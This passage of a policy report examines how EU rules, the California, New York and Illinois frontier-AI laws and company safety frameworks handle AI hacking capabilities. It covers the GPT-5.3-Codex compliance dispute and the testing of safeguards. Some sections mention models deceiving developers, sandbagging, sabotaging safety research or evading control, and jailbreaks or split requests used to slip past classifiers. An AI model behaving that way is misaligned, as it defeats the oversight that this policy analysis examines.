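The handling of Claude Mythos Preview showed how little the code guaranteed in practice. When Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations in April 2026, UK AISI had already tested it, but European authorities had not. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies *Politico* contacted, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. That agency learned something about how the model worked but could not test it. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the code but would not confirm whether they had discussed Mythos or whether the office had access to it.

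One possible reason is that the Model Report is due when a model enters the EU market. The twelve main partners in Project Glasswing were American, and Anthropic did not name the roughly 40 other organisations that received the model. If none of them used it in the EU, Anthropic may not have owed the AI Office a report, even though someone with such a model could have attacked European networks from anywhere. Even a complete report would have given officials only Anthropic's results, not the model. Marietje Schaake, who chaired one of the code's working groups, told *Politico* that it was a good time to agree on disclosure rules and oversight.

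Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in late May. The two then had to agree on terms, including how much of European systems Anthropic might see while the agency used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Anthropic's models and later easing the restrictions.

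Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later model. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. None of these reports indicates that an EU body received Mythos Preview.

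ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 through negotiation, and it does not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its tests began after other organisations were already using the model, so the tests could help Europe find and fix flaws but could not inform the decision to release it. ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Business Standard cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that UK AISI did not get it either.

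## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Developers send the EU's AI Office a confidential Model Report, but California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with much the same structure, which take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a state agency to approve a model before release, and none has a rule specifically for hacking tests. The three states share a definition of "catastrophic risk" that covers some AI cyberattacks but not others, and this definition largely determines whether developers must include the results of such tests in a public report.

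### Whom SB 53 covers

California's governor approved SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's executive order used the same figure. California's count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can cross the threshold by further training a model it already has.

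The stricter duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a report with each new model, but it only has to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model with stronger hacking capabilities than any other without publishing any test results. The law's fines also apply only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller company that published no report.

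Like Biden's order, SB 53 would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power than its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them.

### What a large developer must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using its models internally. It must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests, as under the Seoul commitments,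 but in California it can be fined for violating its framework.

The second document is the transparency report, due before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It can include this information in a system card.

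The law doesn't require the details that readers need to interpret a hacking test, such as the number of attempts, the token limit or the state of the safeguards. A developer could probably comply with a few sentences saying that it tested the model for autonomous cyberattacks, that the model stayed below its threshold, and that an outside firm helped. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer could report that instead, since the law requires it only to disclose the extent of their involvement.

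The report should be due when the first trusted partners receive the model, even if the public never does, because deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use. Access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. Lending a model to UK AISI for testing would clearly fall under this exception, but giving it to a bank to find flaws in the bank's own software probably would not. A developer might still argue that its early partners were helping to evaluate the model, and the law includes no test for deciding which purpose is primary.

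A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The grounds for redaction would cover a working exploit or a result from the NSA's classified benchmark. They seem less likely to cover the number of attempts in a test, but a developer can leave that out anyway because the law doesn't require it.

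The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This gives the short summaries some value, because a company that saw its model complete a large attack unaided would risk breaking the law if it wrote that it had found no sign of danger.

### Confidential summaries and penalties

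A company may use a model internally for months before a transparency report is due. California therefore requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The office must allow only staff who need the information to see the summaries, which are exempt from public records requests.

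The internal-use summaries could give the state an early warning about a model that outsiders have not yet seen. However, they cover risks from the company's own use, such as a model evading its overseers, and not what criminals could do with the model after release. The law lets the office share incident and whistleblower reports with the federal government and other agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

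Employees who assess or manage these risks are protected if they report a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The state has no duty to check the published summaries against the underlying data, so these employees may be the only people who could reveal that a summary left out a bad test result.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%. A large developer is therefore more likely to worry about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

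### What counts as a catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data could count, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

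- giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A model can therefore create a catastrophic risk by helping someone build a weapon, but helping someone hack is not enough on its own.

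Suppose a model can find flaws and write working exploits in minutes but loses track of long operations, so a person has to choose each step. A gang with modest skills uses it to shut down a hospital chain, causing $2 billion in damage and more than 50 deaths. The definition doesn't appear to cover this risk, even if the gang could not have carried out the attack without the model. The harm is large enough, but people directed the attack throughout, the weapon was not one of the four listed kinds, and the model never escaped anyone's control.

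The other model can conduct a whole attack alone. A criminal gives it the name of a payment company and leaves it running overnight. It breaks in, spreads through the network and destroys records worth $2 billion. This fits the definition much better, but the law doesn't specify how much oversight is "meaningful" or who must exercise it. A developer might argue that the criminal supervised the attack by choosing the target, or that its own staff were monitoring the model's use. But if choosing a target counted as meaningful oversight, the cyberattack provision would cover almost nothing except attacks that a model started by itself, which seems too narrow.

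The requirement for a single incident narrows the definition further. If the second model broke into 200 companies and cost each of them $20 million, the total would be $4 billion, but each break-in would fall far below the threshold. The campaign would meet the definition only if a court treated it as one incident.

Some hacking tests fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk much better than others. When a model completes a cyber range unaided, the result is directly relevant to whether it could attack without supervision, which the definition covers. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps human attackers, a risk that SB 53 mostly leaves out for cyberattacks, even though almost all the companies' own thresholds refer to it. The EU code covers both risks.

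Legislators had some reason to treat hacking differently from weapons. Programmers and security staff need expert help finding flaws every day, while very few people have a legitimate need for help making a nerve agent. But even if the definition had included assistance with cyberattacks, it would not have covered ordinary security work, because the developer would still have to foresee a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

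The gap matters most for a model that stalls partway through a cyber range but would succeed with a few hints from a human. Its developer could conclude that the model posed no catastrophic cyber risk and publish nothing about how much it helped attackers. Many developers disclose such results anyway, and SB 53 encourages them to go beyond its requirements. The Department of Technology's annual review need not address the gap, because "catastrophic risk" is not among the definitions that the law requires the department to reconsider.

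### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the model had triggered the "High" cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework requires safeguards for such models to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

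OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". The company said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently over long periods.

The two sides therefore disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. Such disputes are predictable when a law requires companies to follow rules they write themselves. If OpenAI's framework made the safeguards depend on the cyber threshold alone, releasing the model without them would be a violation, even if OpenAI honestly read the rule differently. SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements, including a company's statements about its own compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework. An honest mistake might still lead to a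 smaller fine.

Under the law, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with reasons, within 30 days, but it can act on the change before publishing it. A company could therefore relax a safeguard, release a model under the revised framework and publish the revision several weeks later. If OpenAI's statement was a clarification, as the company described it, rather than a material change, the 30-day rule did not apply.

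OpenAI could also have argued that the disputed promise was not legally part of its framework. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks, so a promise about some lesser cyber risk might not count, even if it appears in the same document. That argument would be weak in this case, because the disputed safeguards were meant to keep a model from deceiving or escaping its overseers, and a model that evades control is one of the three kinds of danger in the definition of catastrophic risk. The argument would be stronger for a promise that concerned only help to human hackers.

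Only the attorney general, not The Midas Project, can sue for the penalty. The group's complaint still shows one benefit of the law, which is that outsiders can compare a developer's published framework with its published safety report and point to possible contradictions. But the dispute also gives other developers a reason to make vague promises, because it is harder to prove that a company broke them.

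### What New York adds

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantially rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The new version uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states.

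The bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. This small difference in wording might give New York's attorney general a somewhat better case against a company whose framework was too vague to test.

New York's law defines catastrophic risk the same way, so it would not cover the skilled assistant in the first example either. The three states' laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

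| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
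| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Few hacking cases will qualify as critical incidents, so New York's shorter reporting deadline will rarely affect them. The three laws count an incident as critical if a catastrophic risk causes harm, or if someone is hurt because a model escaped control or an outsider gained access to its weights. They also count cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into a company and caused $50 million in losses without injuring anyone, its developer would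 usually have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived it.

New York could contribute most through its power to make rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new office may issue regulations that include "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency". The office could perhaps use this power to require developers to state the model version, token limit and number of attempts for each hacking test. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over transparency reports.

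The New York office also has more control over the confidential summaries on internal use. A developer needs the office's agreement to file less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to give notice. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general where appropriate. If a summary showed that a developer's staff were using a dangerous model with few safeguards, the officials who enforce the law could learn about it before the model's public release.

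### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois passed SB 315 with support from both parties. The House voted 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the bill became law in July 2026. Its most important addition is a required independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one.

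The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies.

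The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The report must also describe any material deviation, the explanation for it, and the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the full text.

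For hacking tests, an auditor could check whether the company ran the evaluations its framework promised and whether the published summary matched the results. If a system card reported that a model stayed below the cyber threshold, the auditor could check this against the test logs. In a case like the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the auditor would also have to decide whether the company had followed its framework. That independent reading would carry more weight than either side's, although a court could still disagree with it.

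But the audit covers compliance with the law, not the danger of the model. The auditor doesn't have to repeat any hacking test, and a company that runs a weak test has complied if its framework calls for one. Because audits are annual and releases are more frequent, a model launched just after one audit could be on the market for about a year before the next. The audit is better suited to finding a careless or dishonest testing process than to catching a dangerous model in time.

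State officials may also see less than the auditor does. The developer must give the agency and the attorney general access to the audit report on request, but the law allows redactions even then. Another provision exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public records requests, which implies that they might sometimes obtain one, though the law does not specify how.

Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about models more easily. This would help researchers compare companies if the summaries contained comparable figures, but without a rule on which figures to include, a summary may consist of a few general sentences.

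### California's new framework for auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency will run the framework from 1 January 2027, and the organisations will have to show appropriate expertise, according to the California State Senate's press release on the signing. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

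Neither law appears to require a frontier developer to commission a hacking test, but both may make outside testing more credible. Under SB 53, developers must report how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the law sets no standard for those evaluators, so a developer can describe a friendly consultant and a rigorous laboratory in similar terms. If the state recognises qualified organisations, readers will have some basis for telling them apart. Developers that need an auditor to meet the Illinois requirement might also use California's registry to find one.

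The recognised organisations may lack the skills to evaluate cyber capabilities. An independent auditor who is competent at reviewing a company's procedures may still be unable to build a cyber range or judge whether a model had enough tokens to finish one. If California's standards do not distinguish between these skills, registration will be weak evidence that a cyber evaluation was sound.

### Federal efforts to override state law

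The Trump administration wants a single federal AI law to replace differing state rules. In April, Wiley described New York's law as in tension with that aim. Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October, so no federal law had replaced the three states' requirements. Anthropic's draft federal bill would override certain state laws, while the coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

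The three states use the same thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same reports. So far, this makes the usual argument for a single law, that companies cannot cope with fifty sets of rules, fairly weak for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a national standard in practice, since developers offer their most advanced models across the country. Differences such as the Illinois audit still add work, and a fourth state could choose quite different rules.

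California and New York can let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict. The developer would still have to publish transparency reports, including its risk summaries. Illinois allows a federal standard to substitute for its whole act, but only if that standard also requires equivalent independent audits. The federal framework of August 2026 is unlikely to qualify, because participation is voluntary and Executive Order 14409 requires neither incident reports nor audits.

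Even if Congress passes nothing, a federal contract could limit what Californians learn. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a developer signed a contract with the NSA that forbade it to reveal that the agency had tested a model, the contract would take priority on that point over SB 53's requirement to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The developer would still have to publish a summary of its own assessments.

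## Company safety frameworks and what system cards report

The EU code and the state laws leave each developer to decide how good at hacking a model must be before it needs extra safeguards. Developers set that level in their safety frameworks, which companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have frameworks that treat advanced hacking as a key risk. But the frameworks differ on how skilled the attacker is, how well protected the target is and how much the model must do alone. So the same test result could lead to new safeguards at one company but not at another.

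### How six companies define the danger

In its February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum describes an emerging consensus on two dangers: models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that can carry out an entire attack without human help. The table summarises the thresholds that the Forum collected in January 2026.

| Company | What the model must be able to do |
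|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person, beyond what public research and tools offer, to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
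| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a corporate-scale network that follows best security practice, automatically and from start to finish |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams at scale |
| Microsoft, High | Meaningfully help someone of low to medium skill to carry out highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
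| Microsoft, Critical | Meaningfully help a low-skilled person to find and exploit major flaws, or enable well-funded experts to use new strategies against hardened targets |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal |

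Anthropic has since adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has adopted version 3.1 of its framework, so the current wording of both documents may differ.

The companies agree more on the kind of danger than on where to set the threshold. A model that takes over an undefended corporate network in a cyber range, as Claude Mythos Preview did in UK AISI's tests, would probably reach Microsoft's High level, since an attacker with modest skills could use it to disrupt weakly protected companies. The same result would not put the model at Meta's Cyber 1, where the target must have measures such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. It would also not be enough to decide whether the model meets Amazon's threshold, because finding flaws that the designers planted is weak evidence that a model can find new ones. At OpenAI, the answer would depend on whether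 the network counted as "reasonably hardened". Each company would look at other tests too, but readers learn little from the statement that a model is "below the threshold" unless they know which company's threshold is meant.

Several important terms have no agreed meaning. The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what counts as "significant" uplift, and that companies do not agree on what "state of the art" security is. Google DeepMind's threshold, as quoted, refers to expected harm but does not settle whether many small attacks can add up to severe harm. A model that raised the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack by one percentage point would add $200 million in expected harm, and so would a model that enabled 200 extra attacks costing $1 million each. The Forum lists such cumulative uplift as an open question for the whole industry.

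Most of the thresholds also concern attackers with limited skills. Frameworks generally do not discuss how expert, well-funded groups might use a model, though Microsoft's Critical level is the clearest exception. The Forum acknowledges that such groups may be able to do the most harm, but suggests that they may gain less immediate value from AI tools. That may be true of any one attack, but a tool that saves experts several days on each exploit would let them attack many more targets.

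Most companies chose thresholds based on capability because the alternatives have larger drawbacks. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of risk, and estimating risk directly involves too much guesswork. The Forum suggests combining approaches by using computing power to choose which models to examine, then comparing each with an existing model to see whether it is materially more capable. This could still miss a small model trained specifically for hacking.

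### What OpenAI's levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds are far higher than those in California's SB 53. A cyberattack that caused $50 billion in damage could be catastrophic under that law but would fall short of what OpenAI calls severe harm.

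OpenAI's High level addresses the risk that automation will greatly increase the number of familiar attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. The Critical level addresses the risk of attacks unlike any that defenders have seen before, against military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

A model at the High cyber level needs strong protection against theft, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. Before large-scale internal use, it also needs safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI also commits to contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefence.

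The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex centred on the framework's requirement for safeguards against misalignment. The framework's table of safeguards states this requirement without conditions. OpenAI argued that it applies only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which matches wording in the neighbouring column describing the risk. Another table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category, but places this in the row about long-range autonomy. The unconditional wording favours the Midas Project, though the layout makes OpenAI's reading possible.

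To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset pass marks. Staff test a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, using the most capable settings and the best tools available. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what attackers might achieve. If a model shows signs of deliberately underperforming, staff must work around the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

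The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence, such as tests by human experts or outside organisations. Reaching a pass mark does not automatically put a model at the High level, because the group weighs all the evidence. The group then reviews a second report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, but the framework gives no outsider a veto.

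*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and pointed out that a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it could automate their work. This gap is serious if a company waits for evidence of automation. The critique also said the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. OpenAI nevertheless placed Astra there on 1 September 2026, less than 17 months after publishing the framework. *Path to Astra* announced it as the company's first model at that level.

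The framework contained no safeguards for Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company does not appear to have published a new version before designating Astra, though the announcement included a section on the safeguards that Critical models require. OpenAI had defined the Critical level well in advance but had not specified the safeguards for it, so outsiders had no earlier standard for judging them.

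Meserole, who heads the Forum, argued in his June testimony that the latest models' cyber capabilities were in line with long-term trends and should not have surprised anyone. He cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% in early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. Coding scores are only indirect evidence about hacking, but if he is right, OpenAI had time to write its Critical safeguards earlier.

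### Google DeepMind's earlier warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats hacking as a form of misuse, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation. It covers safe deployment and protection against theft separately. The company calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In a post later updated, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies safety measures before a model reaches one of these levels, and that its assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

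Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains. According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk once it becomes significant, but before it becomes critical. An intermediate level is useful because test results are imprecise. With a single threshold, a model that scored just below it might receive no special treatment, even though a few more attempts at the tests could have put it above.

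The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks. The new standard starts from a level defined by the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. This matters for hacking because someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the company's classifiers or monitoring.

### From an imagined attack to a test

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies choose their tests by working backwards from a possible attack. The company first identifies the worst outcomes, perhaps by studying past attacks such as the NotPetya malware or the Morris worm. It then writes a scenario that specifies the attacker, the flaw, the techniques and the likely damage. Next, it divides the attack into steps and identifies the ones that currently stop most attackers. Finally, it tests whether the model makes those steps much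 easier than other available resources do.

The Forum suggests testing for five abilities:

- planning an attack, for example by gathering information about the target
- finding a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining greater privileges and moving through a network
- attacking a hardened target without help.

Under this method, the significance of a score depends on what attackers can already do. Criminals can already collect public information about companies cheaply, so a model that does this very well may add little danger. A model with only modest skill at turning flaws into reliable exploits could be much more dangerous if most attackers previously failed at that step. The Forum advises companies to consider the five abilities together, since a model that is moderately good at all of them may be able to link them into a full attack.

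The result still depends on what the company compares the model with. Amazon's threshold measures help beyond "publicly available research or tools". If those tools include open-weight AI models, a new Amazon model could make a novice far more capable and still offer little uplift, because another developer had already released a similar model. OpenAI partly avoids this problem. One of its criteria for tracking a danger is whether people could cause the harm with existing tools, and it gives tools available in 2021 as an example. A fixed baseline also makes it easier to tell how much risk has grown over several years, rather than only how much the latest model adds.

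### What the companies' tests covered

The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in their model documents, only two of which were cited by more than one company. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all used Cybench, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview has since completed every task in Cybench, and SWE-bench Verified tests general programming, not hacking. The list isn't exhaustive, but it includes no cyber benchmark common to all six companies.

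The Forum's appendix includes ten developer reports on particular models or model families from 2024 and 2025. Nine include capture-the-flag tests, three include cyber ranges, and only one, Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, includes an uplift study. These evaluations match the companies' thresholds poorly, because almost all of the thresholds concern uplift. Developers could reasonably infer some uplift from strong results on ranges, but most of the reports don't include ranges either.

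The appendix lists capture-the-flag tests for all three Google reports. It also lists red-teaming for the original Gemini report and knowledge questions for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, but nothing else for the Gemini 3 Pro report. It doesn't list a cyber range for any of them, though a range would have provided better evidence of the models' ability to carry out a long attack.

Meta used five methods for Llama 3 in 2024: an uplift study, a cyber range, capture-the-flag tests, a capability benchmark and a test of safeguards. For its Code World Model in 2025, the appendix lists only a capability benchmark. This may reflect differences between the models as much as a change in Meta's practice. Either way, readers cannot tell from the two results whether the risk rose or fell.

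The appendix records the type of test but not the number of attempts, the token limit or the state of the safeguards. The Forum could publish a common table for its members to complete with each new model. It has already said that the lack of standard test conditions makes results harder to compare, and the companies could complete the table without agreeing on a threshold.

### Testing the safeguards

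Once a model crosses a threshold, its developer has to show that the safeguards work. The Forum recommends testing each safeguard separately and then all of them together, because safeguards that work individually can still leave a gap when combined. Testers should try the same dangerous request several times, spread it over a long conversation, and combine it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. They should also test the system in the form customers will use.

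A classifier's recall is the share of dangerous requests that it blocks, and its precision is the share of blocked requests that are dangerous. Suppose 100 out of a million cyber requests are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 dangerous requests but also 9,999 legitimate ones, so its precision is only about 1%. If a system card reported only the 99% recall, the safeguard would look excellent, and readers would not see how many legitimate requests from defenders it blocks.

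Misuse is especially hard to detect in cybersecurity because an attacker and a defender may send identical requests. Classifying a request often requires information about who sent it and what system they want to test. Attackers can also break a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces and send them from several accounts. Developers therefore monitor how people use a model over time, though this can intrude on privacy and wrongly flag honest researchers.

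Changing the model itself is only a partial solution. Training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability remains, and further training can undo the refusals. Researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge altogether, but the Forum describes these methods as largely experimental and not widely used against hacking.

Even good safeguards protect only the developer's own service. Meserole warned Congress about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. The new model can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. If its developer then releases the weights, attackers can use it without anyone monitoring them. The technical concern is sound, because no American company's framework can control how someone else deploys a distilled model. However, the companies Meserole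 represents also have a commercial interest in restricting distillation, since they compete with the companies they accuse of it. The six-company consensus also does not include xAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

### How companies weigh the benefits to defenders

The Forum expects companies to consider how a model helps defenders as well as attackers. Defenders can use it to find flaws, write and test patches, sort through security alerts and rewrite old software in safer programming languages. Some frameworks include these benefits in risk assessments, but the Forum offers no method for comparing them with the harm attackers could do. The Forum argues that decisions about acceptable trade-offs need input from security experts, policymakers and others outside the companies.

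Programmes for trusted partners try to let defenders benefit first through early access. Deciding whom to trust is difficult because applicants can forge credentials, change employers or misuse their access from inside a legitimate organisation. Strict checks can also exclude small organisations without the staff to complete them. Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were particularly exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers once ignored. The organisations that would gain most from early access may therefore be the least able to obtain or use it.

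A count of newly discovered flaws is weak evidence that defenders are ahead. A discovery helps a hospital only after someone writes a patch and the hospital installs it, and attackers may find the same flaw in the meantime. A company that justified releasing a model rated High by its benefits to defenders would make a better case by publishing how many flaws its partners had fixed, and how quickly.

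### What OpenAI promises to disclose

For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above a High threshold, the company also promises to publish information about its safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to publish the number of attempts.

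OpenAI's promise of outside testing has similar limits. If OpenAI decides a deployment needs deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible". The section on transparency contains no promise to send cyber results to a government.

All six members of the Forum have joined a voluntary agreement to share information privately with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help them respond quickly to a common danger, but it gives the public no way to check what they have learned. Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen such arrangements instead of creating new ones, and to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control laws.

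In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its safety framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. It adopts California's figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and divides cyber risk into three tiers. Tier 3 closely matches the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, and much of Tier 2 matches the High level.

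Tier 1 is the lowest tier, but it is broader than that suggests. It includes models that give material technical help to active cyber operations using known methods, and its examples include campaigns against several organisations. Such help could do considerable damage because many victims have not fixed known flaws. OpenAI describes the tiers as measurable, but the public text gives no test scores or other figures for assigning a model to a tier.

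The new framework also does not specify safeguards for each cyber tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The EU code requires more detail, but OpenAI could provide that in the full framework it gives to the AI Office. On outside evaluation, OpenAI says only that it may seek expert input, although as a signatory of the code it must normally use independent evaluators.

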